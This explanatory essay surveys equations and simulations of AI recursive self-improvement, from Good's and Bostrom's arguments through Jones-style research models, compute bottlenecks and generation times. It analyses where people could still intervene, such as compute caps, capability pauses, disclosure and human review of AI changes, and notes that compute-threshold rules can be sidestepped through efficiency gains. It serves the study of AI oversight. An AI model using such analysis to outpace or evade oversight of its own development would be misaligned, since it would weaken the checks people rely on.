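# Simulation models of AI self-improvement and where people could still intervene

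## The feedback loop and the parts of a model

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI contributing to the research that produces more capable AI, however much of the work people still do. It forms a feedback loop because each better system gives researchers more help in building the next. For decades this was speculation about future machines. But in November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with code, "with substantial uncertainty".

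Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that there are not yet even clear frameworks for thinking about how recursive self-improvement (RSI) is likely to turn out. Researchers use equations and simulations to try to supply one. A model of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research may show where people could still step in to slow or redirect the process, but that depends a good deal on what the modeller has put into it.

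In a research note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people use "RSI" for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for research that runs without people. Whether RSI has begun can therefore depend on the definition.

### One trip around the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws the loop as a small diagram of arrows. For example, a company's staff might use its current AI model, which can write code and run experiments, to help them find a better way of training models. This raises algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute (computing power spent on training) a given capability requires. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham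 and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 for one fixed target, matching the accuracy with which OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 predicted text.

The company then trains a new model, and the result depends on both the efficiency of the training method and the amount of hardware. In the simplest version, the two multiply, so ten times the efficiency on the same chips has the same effect as ten times the chips with the old method. The new, stronger model joins the research, and the loop repeats.

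People still contribute ideas and judgement to the loop. Testing an idea takes experiment compute, which is separate from the compute that trains the released model, and training needs data. In a wider loop, a stronger model earns more revenue, which buys more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to turn more slowly. The time taken by one trip around the loop also varies a lot. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and gives months for a better design of pretraining (the long first stage of training) and seconds for a redesign of the software scaffold around a finished model.

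### Good's argument and Bostrom's equation

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". In the less famous second half of the passage, which Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

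Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input holds the loop back. Good's argument establishes that each machine improves on the last, but not by how much. Suppose the first gain is 10 percent, the second 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent and so on, halving each time. Every machine is then better than the one before, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the starting point.

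The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the size into an equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The rate at which a system's intelligence I improves equals optimization power O, the effort going into improving it, divided by recalcitrance R, its resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

The left side is the rate of change of I over time. Once the system does most of the work on itself, O grows in proportion to I, and how I grows then depends on recalcitrance, R. Ben Hoffman works through the cases in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows at a steady rate. If R falls as I rises, growth is faster than exponential.

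In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) thinks it plausible that recalcitrance rises, because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. He also objects that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities, a serious problem for anyone who hopes to measure them. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Benthall counts exponential growth as an intelligence explosion, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

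### Stocks, flows and three kinds of growth

Later models keep Bostrom's basic shape but replace his quantities with ones that someone might measure. They distinguish stocks from flows. A stock is an amount at a given moment, such as the chips a company owns or the algorithmic efficiency it has reached. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, such as chips arriving or improvements made per month. Parameters are numbers that set how strongly one quantity affects another, and modellers estimate them from data or, failing that, guess. Feedback exists wherever the size of a stock affects how fast that stock changes.

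Many of these parameters are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along a loop to get its strength, so one weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak. In an invented example, 1 percent more efficiency makes a model 0.5 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capability speeds up the flow of improvements by 0.8 percent. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so 1 percent more efficiency speeds up the flow of improvements by 0.4 percent.

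How a stock grows under feedback depends on how its flow responds to its size. A common form, which Ord uses as his starting point, is dA/dt = k·A^p, where A is the stock, k sets the pace and the exponent p sets the feedback. With p = 0 the stock has no influence on its own growth. With p = 1, doubling the stock doubles the flow. With p = 2, doubling the stock quadruples it. Here is what happens when A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year, so that all three curves set off at the same speed:

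| Years elapsed | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.70 | 200 |

Doubling times show the difference best. The linear curve takes two years to double and four more to double again. The exponential curve takes about 1.4 years every time. The hyperbolic curve takes a year, then six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to two years, so the curve passes every finite value before the two years are over. On a graph, it climbs towards a vertical asymptote at two years.

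Any exponent above 1 produces such a line in this equation, but the line can be far off. With p = 1.1 and everything else the same, it is at twenty years. After two years, that curve has reached 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential. Nobody measuring AI capabilities today could reliably tell the two apart, although only the p = 1.1 curve goes to infinity in a finite time.

### What a vertical asymptote means

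The best-known asymptote in a social model fell on November 13, 2026. It comes from *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in *Science* in November 1960. They had fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population and found that growth was accelerating. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the curve implied that the population's doubling time would shrink from 30 years in 1960 to five years in 2016 and only six months in late 2025. It matched the real figures until the 1990s. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way.

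An asymptote therefore marks a time before which the model must stop fitting, because something the modeller left out has become important. It does not mean that anything will become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone working on intelligence explosions believes it will. The usual candidate for the missing factor is a ceiling, which can have almost no effect early on. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, a stock at one thousandth of its ceiling grows only 0.1 percent more slowly than it would with no ceiling. At half its ceiling, it grows half as fast as it would with none.

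A model with an asymptote can still be useful. As Ord notes, the hyperbola may hold for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capability. People would have to live through that period. The lack of an asymptote is not very reassuring either, because if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

Sometimes the infinity is harmless and comes from the choice of measure. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes. If the system stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, that average goes to infinity, while its success rate reaches 100 percent.

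Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the doomsday and instead expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population. The wording of von Foerster's paper supports this kind of reading, since it says population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millennia". A conditional model like this fails only if the condition holds and the result doesn't follow, whereas a forecast fails if its date passes without the predicted event. Good made both kinds of claim. His twentieth-century date was wrong, but that doesn't affect his claim about what a machine of that kind could do.

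The conditional use matters more for anyone looking for places to intervene. A modeller can run the same equations once with a pause or a smaller supply of chips and once without, then compare the results. This only works if the model has a term for the thing people would change. Von Foerster's curve related population to time and had no term for policy.

### Jones's research equation

Most economic models of RSI borrow their central equation from work that had nothing to do with AI. In the early 1990s, many theories of economic growth implied that an economy with more researchers should grow at a permanently faster rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. Its equation for the flow of new ideas is

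dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

In Jones's work, A is the stock of ideas or technology. In the AI versions, A is usually algorithmic efficiency, and the left side of the equation is the flow of improvements to it.

L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive that labour is.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for the duplicated effort and the need to coordinate when people work at the same time. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 41 percent more.

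β (beta) stands for "fishing out": the easy ideas go first. Say β is 0.5 and efficiency has risen fourfold. The flow of improvements has then doubled, but it flows into a stock four times as large, so the percentage growth rate has halved. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes that rate fall as A rises.

Research effort therefore has to keep growing to hold the growth rate steady. The return to research, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. In Jones's model, the extra effort comes from a growing population, so the long-run growth rate depends on population growth. With AI, more efficient models can do more research on the same chips, so research labour L rises with efficiency A, creating a feedback loop. If AI does all the research and λ exceeds β, the acceleration is self-sustaining and needs no growth in staff or chips.

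The equation simplifies by treating λ and β as constants, an assumption Cunningham and colleagues decline to make. When A stands for efficiency, the model also leaves out growth in the quality of AI labour and describes only growth in its quantity. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

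### What counts as a control point

A control point is a moment or quantity at which people can observe the process, can change it, and would alter the outcome by doing so. A candidate that meets only two of these three conditions can still be useless.

Observations have to arrive in time to be useful. If a loop takes three months and a regulator receives figures about it once a year, the regulator can be four generations behind. Some of the most informative quantities are not public. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, looked for data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research and found none.

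Someone must also have the power to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that rules which apply only once a company releases a model to the public do not address the risks of automated research inside the company. Whether anyone can act in time also depends on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, sorts takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). A legislature could respond to a slow takeoff and perhaps to a moderate one, but in a fast one only arrangements already in place could help.

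Only the last test requires a model, because whether an action changes the outcome depends on the parameters. Ord's list of restrictions on RSI includes speed limits on the monthly rise in capability and enforced pauses when capability reaches certain levels. In stock-and-flow terms, a speed limit caps a flow, and the level of a stock triggers such a pause. Suppose a government orders a company to halve its research effort. In Jones's equation, the pace of improvement immediately halves if λ is 1, but the company keeps 81 percent of it if λ is 0.3. If the order covers only human staff when AI supplies nine-tenths of the research labour, the company can comply in full and lose at most 5 percent of its pace.

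## When feedback outruns diminishing returns

Hiring takes time and good researchers are scarce, which limits how fast a company can increase its research effort by adding people. It can add AI researchers faster, because any discovery that lets a system run on less computing power also lets the company run more copies of it. Whether this is enough to speed up progress depends on the balance between λ (duplicated effort) and β (the exhaustion of easy ideas).

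### The condition

Suppose AI systems do all the research and a company runs them on a fixed amount of compute, C. If algorithmic efficiency A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many systems, so research labour is

L = C × A

This assumes that methods which make a system cheaper to train also make it cheaper to run, by about the same factor. Jones's equation then becomes

dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

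According to Ord, computer scientists modelled this kind of feedback well before economists did. Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up the improvement of computer hardware.

The exponent on A is now 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when that exponent exceeds 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when the return to research, r = λ/β, is above 1. This is because doubling efficiency doubles the labour, which multiplies the flow of improvements by 2^λ, but also makes the next doubling 2^β times harder. Ord uses r for the exponent itself. Both versions of r cross 1 at the same point, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 the return to research is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1.

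With those values, a first doubling of efficiency that takes six months is followed by doublings that each take 2^(−0.1), or 93 percent, as long as the one before. If β is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes 11 percent longer than the one before.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Exponent on A | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
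| All ten doublings | 45 months | 100 months |

If every doubling took six months, ten would take 60 months. The accelerating and slowing cases take a while to separate, though. After two years, efficiency has doubled 4.5 times in the accelerating case and 3.5 times in the slowing one, compared with four times under steady growth. Anyone hoping to use r as a control point would have to tell these cases apart with imperfect measurements.

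### An explosion in software alone

The condition matters most if AI can meet it without new chips, because chip factories take years to build. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines what happens if AI takes over all of AI research while the hardware stays the same. It starts from a toy model in which AI systems write the research papers.

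One AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the six papers for the second doubling, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen for the third, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes a month and a half and the third takes just over a month. The doublings keep getting faster, and efficiency approaches infinity at eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed per doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time.

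Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Over many doublings, the fizzle has an r of about 0.63 and the explosion an r of about 1.7. When research effort grows at a steady rate, this definition agrees with λ/β.

Software can still improve quickly in a fizzle. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. With an r of 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures ignore duplicated effort by setting λ at 1. A lower λ makes doubling times change more gradually. With λ at 1, an r of 1.2 would cut each doubling to 89 percent of the last, compared with 93 percent in the example above. So r determines whether progress speeds up, while how sharply it does so also depends on λ.

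The starting pace is a guess. Forethought reasons that the compute used to train a frontier system can afterwards run many copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands for the systems of early 2025 and many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do the work might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people.

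### Adding up the loops

In Eth and Davidson's toy model, AI does everything, through a single feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues use a method that also handles more complicated cases. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops that lead from efficiency back to the flow of improvements. If the total is above 1, a 1 percent rise in efficiency speeds up the flow by more than 1 percent, so the growth rate rises as efficiency rises.

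Their baseline model has two loops. In the first, past discoveries directly affect how hard new ones are to make, and in Jones's equation this loop has strength 1 − β. In the second, which they call the core feedback loop, efficiency affects the capability of AI systems, which in turn affects research. With β at 0.5 and a core loop of strength 0.4, the total is 0.9, which is below 1, so progress slows down. When AI does all the research and efficiency simply multiplies the number of AI researchers, the core loop has strength λ, and the condition 1 − β + λ > 1 simplifies to λ > β.

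This method is useful because it doesn't require the exact equation for research. Cunningham and colleagues think people understand too little about the returns to intelligence, or about how AI systems differ from human researchers, to write that equation down, but researchers might still be able to measure how strongly the flow of improvements responds to a more capable model. But the total describes only the present. Their rough calibration puts it below 1 for now, though apparently rising.

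A simple case shows how it could rise without any change in λ or β. If people and AI systems are interchangeable in research and AI supplies a share s of the labour, one percent more efficiency adds s percent to the labour, and the condition becomes s × λ > β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, AI has to supply more than five-sixths of the labour. If it supplies half, the total is 0.8 and progress is slowing down. But with fixed staff and chips, AI's share grows with efficiency, reaching five-sixths once efficiency has risen fivefold. Progress speeds up after that point, though someone watching only the growth rate would have seen it fall until then.

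### What could hold the loop back

People and AI systems are probably not interchangeable, and research also needs things that neither can supply by thinking. An input becomes a bottleneck when more of the other inputs can't make up for a shortage of it. When this happens, the arrow from capability to research in the diagrams weakens as AI improves.

Human judgement could be one bottleneck. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the Jones of the research equation, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If a project has ten equally long steps that must be done in sequence and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the project takes a tenth of the time, and further improvement at those nine steps can't shorten it. If the remaining step is choosing which experiments deserve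 attention, a skill researchers call taste, that limit remains until AI can do this too.

The need for experiments may be a more persistent obstacle, since even a smarter researcher has to test ideas on chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard economic formula for inputs that only partly replace each other. With the formula's substitution parameter at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. If compute and labour have equal weight, the labour term disappears as labour becomes unlimited, and research output levels off at 2^5, or 32, times its starting level. After that, only the direct effect of past discoveries is left. Its strength is 1 − β, where β measures how much harder ideas become to find, so it is less than 1 for any β above zero. An explosion would then require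 ideas to get easier to find over time, in which case human researchers could set one off unaided.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, so the two inputs grow together and the bottleneck doesn't get worse. This works if experiments stay the same size. But if a useful test has to be a fixed fraction of the largest training run, and developers use the efficiency gains to build bigger systems, the number of tests stays the same. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments with less than a thousandth of the compute, which suggests that small tests can be very informative. Cunningham and colleagues think it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with the scale of training.

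Training compute may also limit what a better algorithm is worth. The basic model simply multiplies efficiency by training compute T, but some algorithms only pay off in very large systems. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. Raising both to 20 brings it to 400. In a world like this, automated research on fixed chips soon stops making models any better.

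Research shows that past algorithmic progress favoured large scales. This may be because good algorithms inherently work better at large scales. Or researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large systems because they expected to have large systems, in which case they would have found others if the supply of new chips had stopped. It's hard to tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because compute grew the whole time.

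### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The core loop needs AI that is good at AI research, but not necessarily at other work, such as running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability into a narrow kind that feeds back into algorithms and a broad kind that raises economic output. Only the narrow kind appears in the condition for accelerating efficiency.

Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each efficiency gain improves it and whether that effect is changing. Suppose the loops add up to 1.1, so efficiency is accelerating, but each 1 percent rise in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capability by 0.2 percent. The total for broad capability is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so its growth slows even as efficiency accelerates. This could happen if broad skills depend on data that better algorithms can't replace.

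Cunningham and colleagues think any near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow than broad. They expect it in work that is easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. It could be entirely invisible in productivity figures. The acceleration might not stay narrow, because a system built to optimise benchmarks could find a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help almost everywhere.

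Acceleration can also be real but brief, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training needs two processes, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total to 50, so overall efficiency can never more than double. Early improvements reduce total compute substantially, and the feedback loop may be strong enough to accelerate progress. Later, the other process uses almost all the remaining compute, and the loop weakens.

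A low ceiling has the same effect. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50 percent of what the chip can do, its speed can at most double. AI probably helps most where results take little effort to check, as in making finished models run faster, and least where they take a lot, as in designing new architectures. A spurt might therefore begin with the kind of improvement that has the least room to grow, but nobody has documented this well. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on which algorithms AI is improving most.

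For software as a whole, Forethought sees no reason to expect a ceiling just above the level of human experts. Humans are the first species on Earth able to do science, and it would be a strange coincidence if they were also close to the most intelligent thing possible. The first systems to automate AI research will also probably need far more computation in training than a human brain performs while growing up, so there should be plenty of room to make training more efficient. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero as software nears its physical limits, but it is unclear how much progress will come first.

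### Chips bought with AI's earnings

So far the supply of chips has stayed fixed, which leaves out the wider loop in which a company's revenue from AI pays for more chips. The same loop exists for a whole economy, where AI raises output and some of that output pays for more computing. Using that computing for training makes AI more capable, which raises output further. In principle, this part of the loop could sustain an acceleration even if research stopped finding better algorithms.

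Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening at individual companies. They also note that AI companies mostly spend investors' money, so their budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on revenue from their models.

With several stocks growing at once, a single total is no longer enough. The solution comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which models a network of research sectors where discoveries in one make the others more productive. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, a table lists how much each stock speeds up the growth of every other. Here is an invented one with two stocks:

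| | Effect of 1% more efficiency | Effect of 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of improvements | +0.7% | +0.4% |
| Flow of new chips | +0.4% | +0.7% |

With chips fixed, efficiency has a feedback of 0.7, so its growth slows. Growth in chips would also slow if efficiency were fixed. But if both stocks are 1 percent larger, both flows are 1.1 percent larger, and growth accelerates. That 1.1 is the table's dominant eigenvalue, and acceleration sustains itself when the eigenvalue exceeds 1. In a less symmetrical table, the stocks would have to rise by different percentages for each flow's percentage increase to be the same multiple of its stock's, and the eigenvalue is that multiple.

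Two feedback loops can therefore produce explosive growth together even if neither would alone. In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automated software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model reached a vertical asymptote within six years. They found that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

### Which levers change what

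In these equations, some actions change the pace of progress and others change whether it accelerates. Compute mostly affects the pace. In the first example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, halving C reduces the speed to 66 percent of its original value and leaves the exponent unchanged. This moves the asymptote from about seven and a half years away to a little over eleven. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same distinction in a different model, where more compute, money or staff speeds up development without changing whether small gains amplify themselves.

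Nearly four extra years could still be very valuable. As long as people do some of the research, cutting compute also lowers the AI share of the labour, which can bring the feedback loop back below its threshold. If compute is halved, that effect lasts until efficiency has doubled.

Limits on the growth of chips can do more than a one-off cut because they can weaken an arrow. In the invented table, if 1 percent more efficiency adds only 0.2 percent to the flow of new chips instead of 0.4, the eigenvalue falls from 1.1 to 0.98 and the acceleration is no longer self-sustaining. A tax that takes the same fraction of every chip purchase doesn't have this effect, because it shrinks the flow without changing its percentage response to better AI. A cap on the total stock of chips removes that response, leaving the software loop at 0.7.

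If the software loop is above 1 by itself, limiting chip growth can't bring it below 1, and the remaining ways to intervene are inside the company. The company could keep its newest model out of research for a time, or have people check AI-generated changes before they go into the next system. In Burtsev's model this lowers "operational closure", the fraction of a potential gain that survives testing and integration and reaches a successor. Human involvement alone isn't enough to lower it, because closure can stay high with many people involved if reviewers approve good ideas quickly.

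Rules based on compute become less effective as software improves. If a law requires safety tests for any system above a certain amount of training compute, a tenfold rise in efficiency lets a company build an equally capable system with a tenth of the compute and skip the tests. Forethought therefore recommends that companies measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. It also suggests a commitment not to let progress exceed a certain pace, such as five times the recent one, without precautions in place.

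Steady exponential growth needs r to be exactly 1, which looks very unlikely by chance. Forethought suggests that people might still produce nearly steady exponential growth by imposing restrictions when progress seems too fast and lifting them when it seems too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. This would only work if the restrictions took effect in less time than one cycle of the self-improvement loop.

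### Full automation is a different threshold

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the point when AI can do all of AI research from the start of the explosion. They also distinguish being able to automate research from actually automating it, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed after AI can match them at equal cost.

In the model with interchangeable labour, acceleration started when AI supplied five-sixths of the work. With β at 0.75 and λ at 0.6, acceleration never starts, even when AI supplies all of it. Full automation still gives progress a one-time boost. If it multiplies research labour by ten, progress becomes about four times as fast, and a six-month doubling time drops to six weeks. Each doubling then takes 11 percent longer than the last. After three and a half years, efficiency has doubled about thirteen times and the doubling time is back to six months.

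## How the length of a research cycle limits acceleration

In the equations so far, each improvement takes effect as soon as it is discovered. A real company has to build the improvement into a system, and usually train and test that system, before the improvement can help with research. Capability therefore rises in steps. Ord shows that growth can't reach a vertical asymptote unless the time each step takes, called the generation time, shrinks towards zero.

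The hyperbolic curve in the first table starts at 1 and passes every finite value within two years. If the company can update its research system only every six months, and the pace stays constant between updates, the stock is 3.65 after two years, 19 after three, about 3,200 after four and 1.6 trillion after five. It never becomes infinite, because each update adds a finite amount and only a finite number of updates fit in before any given date, though by the fifth year this would make little practical difference.

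### The condition for an asymptote

Let Tₙ be the time that the nth trip around the loop takes, and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if

Σ Tₙ converges and Σ ΔAₙ diverges to +∞

A has a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many research cycles fit into a finite time and their gains add up to more than any finite amount. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the length of the nth cycle falls as 1/n (a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on), the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if every cycle multiplies A by 2^A. If it falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is an asymptote even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A, although it lies about a hundred years away.

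Solomonoff's model, in which AI labour speeds up the improvement of computer hardware, meets both conditions. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Moravec later found that the speeds don't have to double each time for the total time to stay finite. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, all the generations together take 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the first hundred generations take about ten years, the first ten thousand take about twenty, and the total grows without limit.

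Both models leave out the growing effort that each doubling of computer speed has required. They also require the research cycle to become arbitrarily short. If Solomonoff's cycle could never take less than a month, the doubling time would stop shrinking after the fifth doubling, just before the end of year four. Speed would then double every month, which is ordinary exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year.

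Ord thinks something like this is likely, and describes an explosion in phases. Progress starts as an exponential at human speed and accelerates while the generation time falls. Once the generation time can fall no further, progress stops accelerating and continues as a much faster exponential, then levels off as capability nears some ceiling. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord judged that RSI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but considered even a temporary acceleration a serious danger.

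### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

There is a kind of growth between the exponential and the curve with an asymptote. An example is

dA/dt = A log A

Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord suggests that this could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises slightly as A grows, in proportion to the logarithm of A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because it has no asymptote.

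For any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), with f always positive, the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity gives the time A takes to reach infinity. When f is a power of A, that time is finite for any exponent above 1, which is why the earlier models seemed to offer only exponential growth or an explosion to infinity. Once each improvement takes some minimum time, any feedback stronger than proportional makes A grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity in finite time.

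Monitoring is harder because growth can accelerate without approaching an asymptote. Suppose a capability measure grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. This growth looks like the start of a hyperbola, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, there is no asymptote. Shrinking doubling times don't prove that there is one either, since they can fall towards zero while the generation time stays fixed and each step gets bigger. Ord therefore proposes that frontier companies report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which a model practises tasks with checkable answers. Even so, no finite series of measurements can prove that an asymptote lies ahead, because that depends on everything that happens afterwards.

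### Why the cycle may stop shrinking

Developing a successor to the photolithography used to make today's most advanced chips could take decades. At the other extreme, Ord expects the fastest loops, such as an agent redesigning its own scaffold, to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect a minimum. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of building and testing. In AI training, too, some calculations must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one. Jones's equation implausibly lets enough researchers produce any pace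 of progress, however low λ is.

Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once, which better tools can raise. If the ceiling rises as fast as the effort, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. A return to research above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion. Researchers have barely studied how fast this ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time and finding the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

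### Retraining each model from scratch

If every cycle of self-improvement needs a new model, training time limits how quickly one cycle can follow another. In early 2025, training a frontier model took about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) concludes that retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't prevent it, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If efficiency doubles, the company can train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time, provided the work can be divided among its chips.

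Suppose software has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. Halving the length of the whole cycle then takes six doublings, because one more has to be spent on shortening training. If the first doubling takes a month, this added requirement moves the asymptote from 7.7 months away to 9.2, roughly a fifth longer. The proportional delay is larger in more explosive cases. If one doubling is enough to double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two, and the asymptote moves from 2 months away to 3.4.

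A second calculation gives a much longer delay. It assumes that AI research becomes fully automated while training runs still take 100 days, and that the company splits its compute evenly between research and continual retraining. If three software doublings double the pace of progress, capability goes to infinity after about 16 months, compared with 5 months if improvements needed no retraining. With 30-day runs, it takes about 10 months. Forethought says the delay is longer than in the first calculation because automation arrives before companies have shortened their training runs, which they had already done in the first calculation as progress sped up.

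The length of training runs just before full automation is worth tracking because longer runs may give people several more months to respond. It would matter less if most gains came from better tools, prompting or cheaper operation, which need no new training run. Neither calculation sets a minimum training time, so both end in an asymptote. Ord's theorem would rule out that asymptote if there were a minimum. Forethought presents the note as rough work.

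### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev treats an improvement rather like an infection and calculates whether it leads to more or less improvement on its next trip around the loop. The reproduction number is

R = χa / σ

The recursive gain, *a*, measures how much a small rise in AI's research capability would increase the productivity of later research if nothing limited the effect. Operational closure, χ (chi), is the fraction of that gain that reaches a successor, and σ (sigma) measures how quickly further improvement becomes harder as capability rises. The ratio R is χ*a*/σ. For example, suppose a small advance could make later research 9 percent more productive, two-thirds of that gain reaches the successor, and the same advance makes the next one 4 percent harder. R is then 6/4, or 1.5.

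In the simplest case, capability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and AI does all the research. Then χa equals λ and σ equals β, so R is the familiar return to research, r. Burtsev adds a delay, τ (tau), between an improvement and its effect on research.

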